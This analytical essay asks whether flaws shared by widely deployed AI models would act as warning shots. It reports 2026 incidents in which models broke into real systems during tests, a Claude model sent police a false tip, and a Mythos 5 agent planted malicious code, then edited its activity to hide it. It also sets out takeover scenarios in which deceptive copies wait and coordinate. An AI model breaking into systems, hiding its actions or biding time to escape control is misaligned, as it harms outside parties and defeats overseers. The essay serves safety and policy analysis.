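In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults when it released earlier models, so the discovery was partly that these known faults could have much worse results. The company thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything and released models have additional safeguards.

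AI that reads a developer's logs can also miss faults. When Anthropic tried some new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. They caught the other incidents, and a separate set of monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Kim and colleagues found a related weakness in which a model marking another model's answers accepted mistakes that it would have made itself.

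Anthropic wrote in August that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training exercises as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in use for too long.

### One vendor behind four developers' incidents

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests from the same vendor, Irregular. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during security tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then confirmed that the incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of one issue. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's earliest two were in January and April.

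OpenAI attributed its incidents in these tests to an open internet connection, which it said resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have been a separate problem, in which, according to Anthropic, OpenAI's models had to exploit a software flaw to get out.

Irregular had the widest view of these cases. Anthropic notified it on July 27, and Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, so the private part of the fifth step took a few days at most after someone found the first cases. The public found out much more slowly, through separate announcements that the four companies made over seven weeks. For most of that time, readers could reasonably have thought the failures were unrelated.

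The shared fault was in the test set-up, so it affected models from rival developers. This complicates the remedy of comparing one model's deployers with another's. Someone who compared the four developers would have found problems at all of them and might have concluded that advanced models in general were escaping from tests. The useful clue was the vendor's name. A record that listed only the model and the harm would have omitted it, just as many flaw-reporting forms omit the route by which a user reached a model. The vendor's mistake explains why the models could reach the internet, but not why some of them carried on after seeing signs that their targets were real.

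### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes several kinds of less serious misbehaviour that the company found in its records. For example, models got around restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

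The best-known case began on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms.

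Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police said they learned of it on October 7 and called the delay unacceptable. They then found the tip in their own records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Both organisations had held a record of the event for more than two months, but to the police it was just another spam message, and they had no reason to ask whether an AI model had sent it.

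The discovery came 19 days after Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. Either the search did not include this transcript, or the reviewer rated a false tip as less serious than a break-in. In both cases, the earlier finding that there was nothing else as severe could still be true, but a search for one kind of fault is weak evidence about other kinds.

Tests also filed 20 visa applications on a US government website, one in May and 19 in August. None had been processed when they were discovered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). By July, before the August applications, Anthropic had begun to review its tests for unwanted contact with the internet. If someone had recognised the May application at once, the company might have prevented the other 19.

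Another gap was in the protections around a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes missing filters on the systems Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. The company searched the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic had not considered these systems a source of risk in its February risk report, and it now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems elsewhere that it doesn't know about.

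Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that new tools blocked every case in the October report when the company tried them. But that test covered only known cases, and nobody had thought to test for the summer's most troublesome incidents.

In its September 9 assessment, Anthropic also announced that METR would have wide access to investigate the four break-ins independently. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Preparations for the investigation had already led to the discovery of the January incident, so an outside check can be useful even before it produces findings.

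### Looking for faults in customers' conversations

Customers' conversations are harder for developers to search, because developers have promised to keep them private. Anthropic's best-known method is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It summarizes what many people are doing with a model, without analysts having to read anyone's conversation.

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short description of it, such as the user's request, leaving out private details.
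2. Software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that are close together.
3. Claude gives each group a title and a summary. The system drops groups that come from too few people, and a further check looks for private details that remain.
4. The system arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

The researchers tested the method on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose subjects they knew, and it recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. In real use, Anthropic found networks of accounts that were producing text to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but pooling the conversations showed that many accounts were sending similar requests, a pattern that would be hard to see in a small slice of the data.

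Anthropic's *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) describes a related system, which summarises individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries. It is partly meant to catch harm that is visible only across many exchanges, such as a click farm, where each click on an advertisement looks innocent. Later in 2025, Anthropic applied privacy-preserving analysis to about a million exchanges from its API for its Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude. So it can use these methods on deployers' traffic as well as its own chatbot's.

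Both systems could in principle reveal a flaw in a model. If users of many products began correcting the model's date calculations, an analyst might see a new group of conversations about wrong dates, even if some came from a shop and others from a law firm. That would complete the fifth step without any deployer filing a report.

How well this would work depends on whether users notice the fault and say so in the conversation. Suppose the share of wrong answers rises from 2% to 2.2%, and users dispute one wrong answer in 20. In a sample of a million conversations, disputes would rise from about 1,000 to 1,100. Two such samples would typically differ by about 45 disputes through chance alone, so the increase would be about 2.2 standard deviations, which would suggest a real change but not establish one. If the summariser also mistook one ordinary conversation in 1,000 for a dispute, the increase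 would be only about 1.6 standard deviations. A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance, but the number of disputes, like the number of complaints, also depends on users' habits.

Rare flaws would be harder to find. A fault that affects one conversation in a million would appear about once in that sample, and the rule that drops small groups would remove it. The rule protects people whose requests could identify them, but it also hides problems confined to one small deployer. If nobody disputes a wrong answer, the description of that conversation may record only that a user asked for a summary and received one.

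Judging by what they publish, developers have so far used central analysis more to find misuse than to find ordinary mistakes. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described notable cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas such as fraud, surveillance and influence operations, where the danger comes from what somebody wants to do with the model.

### Conversations the developer cannot search

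A developer can search only the records it holds. It has none for API customers with zero data retention, and the newer safety systems described earlier leave it little to search. A monitor that runs during the conversation can still catch faults that engineers have already specified. But if they learn of a new kind of fault in July, they cannot search April's conversations for it the way Anthropic searched its past tests.

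Deployers that kept their own logs could run that search themselves, but each would cover only a small share of the logs. The developer could combine their results by giving them a common test and collecting the counts, as in the yes-or-no scheme for error rates.

Cloud companies that resell AI models hold other records, as Amazon does for Bedrock. The developer may still have some technical figures. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic could report what share of Bedrock requests had gone to the wrong servers. That figure measured a fault Anthropic already understood, but an engineer looking for an unknown one would usually need to see the bad replies. If Amazon had a reason to search its records and its terms allowed it, it could look for such faults and, because it serves models from several developers, make comparisons that none of them can.

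The developer of an open-weight model may see none of its traffic. A hospital can download the model and run it on its own machines, which helps protect patients' privacy but leaves the developer dependent on what the hospital chooses to report. The hospital may also have altered the model, so a fault it reports might not exist in any other copy. If the developer confirms a shared fault and publishes a corrected version, every organisation with an old copy has to learn of the correction and install it, and the developer may not know who those organisations are.

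## Whether a spreading flaw would be recognised as a warning shot

If somebody establishes that thousands of products share a flaw, the developer can repair it. That repair is enough if the flaw only makes chatbots miscount days. Other flaws are signs of a larger danger, and they serve as warnings only if people recognise that danger. Researchers disagree about which events would count as a warning, and about whether the most dangerous flaws would produce one.

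### Three meanings of the term

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the most capable AI systems would probably be very similar, and that a dangerous one might therefore do irreversible harm without warning. In the discussion that followed, he and the researchers Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo found that they had been using "warning shot" to mean different things.

Shah used "warning shot" in the broadest sense, for any piece of evidence that could create a consensus among experts. He thought politicians act when experts agree and can explain simply what might go wrong. On this view, a fault that a developer catches during training could be enough, even if nobody has been hurt. His example of a minor warning shot was an experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. The experiment became a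 standard illustration of what can happen when developers reward the wrong thing.

Kokotajlo had assumed that an event would count as a warning shot only if somebody died or losses reached millions of dollars. He expected plenty of evidence of danger in any case, and thought the point of a warning shot was to alarm people whom that evidence had not persuaded. During the discussion he shifted towards Shah's definition, mostly because Shah talked to more AI experts than he did.

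Hubinger counted an event as a warning shot only if a model in actual use caused obvious harm, and the harm came from the danger in question. Catching a model deceiving testers in a laboratory would not be a warning shot for deception, but it would be one if the model misbehaved while customers were using it and tried to avoid detection. He compared this to the difference between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example.

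Whether an ordinary model-wide flaw counts as a warning shot depends on the definition. Under Kokotajlo's original definition, the flaw that doubled the document summariser's error rate from 1% to 2% might qualify once somebody had added up the losses of thousands of firms, even if each had lost little. Under Hubinger's, it would not qualify, because the harm is real but hardly obvious. Under Shah's, the size of the loss matters less than whether experts learn something from it, for example that a leading developer can damage a model in an update without noticing.

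The break-ins by several companies' models during security tests in 2026 could meet Shah's definition, since experts can learn a good deal from them. But no one has reported that they caused deaths or losses in the millions. They would also fail Hubinger's test for deception, because customers were not using the models in those tests and Anthropic found no attempt by its own models to evade oversight.

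Shah roughly estimated the likelihood of warnings of different sizes. He assumed that AI would improve without sudden jumps, and that the problem would still be unsolved when AI systems capable of such damage were doing a significant amount of work. He gave a 95% chance of misbehaviour that did minor damage, such as a cleaning robot sweeping dust under the rug knowing its owner would disapprove. He gave 90% for acts comparable to crimes, such as an AI system embezzling from the company it ran, 60% for major damage that would be huge news, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. These were guesses, as he said of the last one, but they show how much the forecast depends on the definition of a warning shot.

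### Whether deceptive copies would wait

Hubinger expected an arrangement much like today's. Training an advanced model would cost far more than running one, so most organisations would buy or copy an existing model. Competitors would imitate methods that had already worked, and developers would use each model to help build the next. He argued that if one model had aims its developer did not intend, most of the others probably would too.

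He then considered a deceptive model, which behaves well during training only because that serves some other aim. If the developer misses the deception, copies of the model will run in thousands of products. A lone deceptive system might act too early because the developer could replace it with a system that had different aims, or a rival system could act first. Copies with the same aims have much less reason to hurry, because their successor would probably share those aims. If the copies can coordinate, they can also wait for the best moment and act together, so the first visible failure could be irreversible.

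This is a serious problem for the many-eyes argument. In the formula for a conspicuous flaw, more total use shortens the wait for discovery only if some small share of outputs is bad. A model that behaves perfectly until it misbehaves produces no bad outputs before then, however many people use it.

Spreading the model might still help, because each product puts it in a different situation, with its own instructions and tools, and in some of them a copy might misjudge its chances and act too soon. If each product had a one in 10,000 chance of such a slip, there would be a 63% chance of at least one across 10,000 products. That figure assumes that the slips are independent, but copies of one model share its strengths and blind spots, so the true chance could be a good deal lower.

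Shah objected that the argument depends on AI systems going suddenly from barely managing any deception to coordinating a successful revolt. If they improved gradually, he expected clumsy attempts along the way.

Kokotajlo answered that no jump was necessary. He argued that an AI system's abilities to take over the world, to deceive people, and to judge whether a takeover would succeed might all improve gradually. But if deception and judgement developed first, the system could hide its aims, and would know that it should, before it could carry them out. He compared this to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has grown steadily for months.

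Shah accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but not that there would be no warning of deception, because a system can deceive people for smaller gains. It might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. People often deceive one another this way, and everyone knows it. Kokotajlo replied that the executive would try to recover the money and would probably shut the system down, so a system with distant aims would have good reason not to try. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system that wanted something it could get quickly and did not care what happened afterwards.

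By the end of their exchange, much of Shah and Kokotajlo's disagreement was about how people would respond to small incidents, which both expected. Shah thought these could make institutions much more careful, while Kokotajlo expected only a moderate increase in caution.

Shah also objected that a deceptive system need not be good at hiding. Hubinger answered that a developer would presumably catch a poor deceiver during training and not release it. Shah considered such a discovery a warning shot, so here they disagreed more about the definition than about what would happen.

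In July 2026, during a security exercise run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Scientific American reported that, when challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI's general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. So at least one capable model has tried to deceive a real person and done it badly, as Shah predicted. However, this agent was trying to complete a task that people had given it, rather than waiting for a chance to pursue an aim of its own.

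Cases like this can't show how many better deceptions succeeded. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which they judged "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." If limited abilities are what keep the risk low, there is less reason for reassurance as models become more capable.

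In Anthropic's experiments, researchers questioned Mythos 5 about one of the break-ins. It was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A model whose answers depend on who will see them is harder to investigate, even if it has no long-term plan.

Shah also doubted that similar systems would share the same aims once companies had fine-tuned them for different work. Hubinger argued that fine-tuning matters less once a model is general enough to do any task, because further training then mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged.

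In the *DataShield* experiments, fine-tuning on harmless examples made some models less safe. But the experiments measured whether models obeyed bad requests, not whether they had hidden aims, and a deployer that only calls a model through an API does no fine-tuning. Separate models may differ more than fine-tuned versions of the same model. In Anthropic's simulation of one break-in, Mythos 5 did severe harm far more often than two newer Claude models. When models differ this much, the worst of them can serve as a warning about the others if people accept the comparison.

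### Why scattered harm may move nobody

Kokotajlo's doubt about small incidents has a counterpart in political science. In 1984 John Kingdon coined the term focusing event for a crisis or disaster that makes officials pay attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly in *After Disaster*, a book about earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper Birkland co-wrote, sets out his definition. The event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls, or could fall, mainly on one place or one community of interest. The public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls this a potential focusing event, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will get.

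The 1989 grounding of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez fits every part of this description. It broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

A flaw that does moderate harm in 500 products fits little of the description of a warning shot. The damage builds up over weeks. The victims are a law firm's clients, a clinic's patients and a shop's customers, connected only by a model they may never have heard of. Each deployer learns of its own cases, the developer may learn the total months later, and the public learns last or not at all. If the flaw costs each deployer $4,000, the total is $2 million, enough to meet Kokotajlo's original threshold. But 500 companies that each wrote off $4,000 would find it much harder to get attention than one company that lost $2 million in an afternoon.

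Detection alone does not change this. Even if an engineer proved beyond doubt that the 500 cases had one cause, an official who read the proof would still see a modest harm that the developer had already repaired.

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21, 2026 shows the contrast. It told the public and Congress at the same time that the company's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. By September 11, members of both parties had demanded information from the company, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Lawmakers reacted quickly because they were alarmed that AI programs might escape human control, and the size of the damage had little to do with it. Their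 alarm fits the part of Birkland's definition about revealing future harm.

However, attention does not always lead to action. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a September 30 hearing at which senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause. DeLeo and colleagues give school shootings as an American example of events that capture attention but seldom change policy, because each side in a bitter dispute promotes its own account of the problem.

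If a developer published a single figure for the harm a flaw had done across all its customers, everybody would learn of it on the same day, and harm that had built up slowly could have some of the impact of a sudden event. Publishing the figure would also draw attention to the developer's own mistake, so developers may not do this often unless the law requires it.

### When small harms did bring action

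Governments can respond to evidence that builds up gradually as well as to sudden disasters. Public health officials mostly work from what political scientists call indicators, which are counts and other measures of a problem that accumulate over time. DeLeo and colleagues compare outbreaks by how long they lasted and how fast cases accumulated.

The paper's main example of slow accumulation is avian influenza. Human cases built up over several years, and the virus never caused a pandemic. American policymakers nevertheless reconsidered how agencies were organised for health emergencies and who would be liable for harm from vaccines. The slow pace helped because it let them prepare before a possible pandemic.

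Harm that accumulates faster can have nearly the same effect as a single disaster. The swine influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 each sickened and killed thousands of people within months, and DeLeo and colleagues compare their effect to that of a sudden shock. COVID-19 did not fit Birkland's definition either, since experts had expected such a pandemic and officials knew of the virus weeks before most of the public. Yet Congress enacted 11 laws in response between March and August 2020, including a relief programme of about $2 trillion. People seemed to respond more to milestones, such as the first 100,000 deaths, than to the daily figures.

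The researchers also counted how often the *New York Times* and the record of debates in Congress mentioned several diseases between 1995 and 2020. The number of cases had a statistically significant relationship with attention in both places only for COVID-19 and for SARS, which spread quickly in 2003. Several Ebola outbreaks in the 1990s and 2000s, with fewer cases confined to particular regions, made little impression on American policymakers. Slow accumulation can therefore serve as a warning shot, but it often fails to.

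DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods which found that one-off disasters tend not to create opportunities for new policy, whereas repeated experience does. This is also a reason not to rely too heavily on single dramatic AI failures, since a series of moderate incidents might prompt action that none of them would alone. The Post Office's Horizon scandal similarly led to action eventually, after journalists and claimants had connected hundreds of scattered losses.

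These cases were easier to recognise as warnings than a flaw in an AI model would probably be. Laboratories could confirm that a patient had avian influenza, and the World Health Organization published running totals. Officials also knew what a pandemic could do, so even a few hundred human infections worried them because of what might follow. If an AI model's summaries began to misstate slightly more figures, no one would publish a total, and few people would see the errors as the beginning of something worse.

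Policymakers may also respond to a warning without addressing its cause. Most of the COVID-19 laws dealt with the pandemic's effects and did little to prevent another. Policymakers who responded to avian influenza prepared for the hazard without trying to remove its source. If AI flaws followed the same pattern, accumulated harm might lead to compensation rules and emergency plans sooner than to changes in how developers train their models.

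### One supplier's mistake or four developers' models

People can disagree about what even a dramatic event means. Birkland (2018) urges caution about the appealing idea that such events reduce ambiguity and so hasten policies that address the real problem. In the 2026 incidents, for example, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems during tests that came from one supplier, Irregular. Someone could conclude that four developers' models had behaved dangerously, or that one supplier had left a connection open.

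In August, The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) took the second view without reservation, with a headline claim that the story "was never about the models." Constantin later described the choice more neutrally, as one between a story about what models can do and a story about how companies manage suppliers.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* presents the events as one underlying issue. Irregular had made up a name for a target company without realising that it matched a real web domain. Most models stayed inside the simulation, and incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The real site lacked several common protections, so most leading models could easily have broken in. Irregular therefore sees nothing particularly notable in the behaviour of any one model.

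In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected sharply that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. The Record also notes that Irregular examined only the mistaken domain in detail, although Anthropic had described other cases, including one in which a model published a malicious software package.

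Models also behaved this way in tests that Irregular did not run, which would not be expected if Irregular's mistake were the whole explanation. OpenAI (2026) states that the Hugging Face break-in was separate, and AISI's exercise in July did not involve Irregular's systems. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's figures. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Of the 19 actions AISI recorded, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

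That result weakens the supplier explanation, but AISI's test was unusual too. Its *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and the internet available. OpenAI said the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that it was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. The Record reported that AISI asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance."

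The test set-up evidently makes a large difference. AISI's ten runs in 122 come to about 8%, more than 800 times the rate Irregular gives for its own tests. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differed and AISI counted acts such as registering outside accounts as well as attacks. Still, a fixed tendency in the models could hardly explain such a wide gap on its own.

A better test is to put different models in the same conditions, where they should behave alike if the conditions explain everything. AISI's count of 17 actions against two suggests otherwise, though it doesn't compare rates, because a single run can contain several actions. Anthropic's simulation is clearer because it compared shares of runs on the same task. Irregular is probably right that breaking into a poorly protected site shows little about a model's skill, but the models did differ in whether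 they chose to do it, which is a separate question.

The most informative evidence comes from changing the information given to a model. If a model attacked a real company only because it misunderstood its instructions, it should stop once the misunderstanding is corrected. Anthropic found roughly this with Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5, by contrast, mostly carried on despite clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and it had sometimes written that its next step would work whether or not the environment was a simulation. A simple misunderstanding explains the behaviour of Opus 4.7 much better than that of Mythos 5.

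Each reading is partly right. The break-ins in Irregular's tests needed both an open connection and a model that would use it, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own. Closing the connection is a remedy for tests, but deployers connect their agents to the internet on purpose. They have to rely more on the model's own restraint, even if such attacks are as unlikely in ordinary use as Anthropic expects.

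Deciding how much weight each cause deserves would require knowing, for each model, how many runs had an open connection and in how many of those the model attacked a real target. Irregular has not published these figures, or even a count of the incidents. Without them, the number of developers is a poor measure of how alarmed to be. Four companies' models responded to one mistake, which is weaker evidence than four unrelated failures, but it still shows that the behaviour was not limited to one company.

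The evidence also arrived after many people had read an explanation. The Next Web's headline appeared a month before Anthropic published the experiments that led it to abandon its first view, that the incidents were mainly operational failures. A flaw spread across ordinary products would invite the same argument, except that the blame would fall on each deployer's set-up instead of Irregular's. Companies would probably investigate it less, since few rerun an ordinary mistake hundreds of times to find out why it happened.

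### Four kinds of flaw and four tests

A flaw serves as a warning shot only if it meets four conditions: somebody notices it, somebody traces it to the shared model, people think it serious enough to act on, and there is still time to act. The table applies these conditions to conspicuous, statistical and rare flaws, and to flaws that a model deliberately conceals, as in Hubinger's argument. The entries are judgements that assume most deployers keep separate records, as they do now. Those for concealed flaws rest on the least evidence.

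| Flaw | Noticed? | Traced to the shared model? | Serious enough to move people? | Early enough to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | Yes. One bad output is enough. | Probably. Users post matching examples, though each deployer suspects its own set-up first. | Rarely. Many obvious faults are merely odd, like Gemini's insults to itself. One that did sudden, grave harm would be an exception. | Usually. People recognised such faults in 2025 within days or weeks. |
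| Statistical | Not by a small deployer, which sees too few errors. A very large deployer or a pooled record could reveal it. | Only if someone compares deployers and knows when the model changed. Harder questions from customers could also explain the rise. | Seldom. Each victim loses little, and the public learns the total late or never. | Often, because the harm builds slowly. But the developer may replace the model before anyone has counted enough cases. |
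| Rare | By luck, or by searching stored logs for a known sign. Most deployers never meet the flaw. | With difficulty. One or two cases look like accidents, unless the developer has the transcript and can rerun the model. | Yes, if a single case is grave. It is sudden and has identifiable victims. | Uncertain. The first grave case may be the first sign, and one of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months. |
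| Deliberately concealed | Uncertain. People caught a clumsy attempt in 2026, but nobody can count the successful ones. | Probably, once someone exposes one copy, since the others run the same model. Until then, the harm may look like a deployer's error or an outside attack. | Yes, if it does visible harm. A laboratory finding might persuade experts and few others. | Perhaps not. Copies that can judge their chances would wait until nobody could stop them. An early slip would leave time. |
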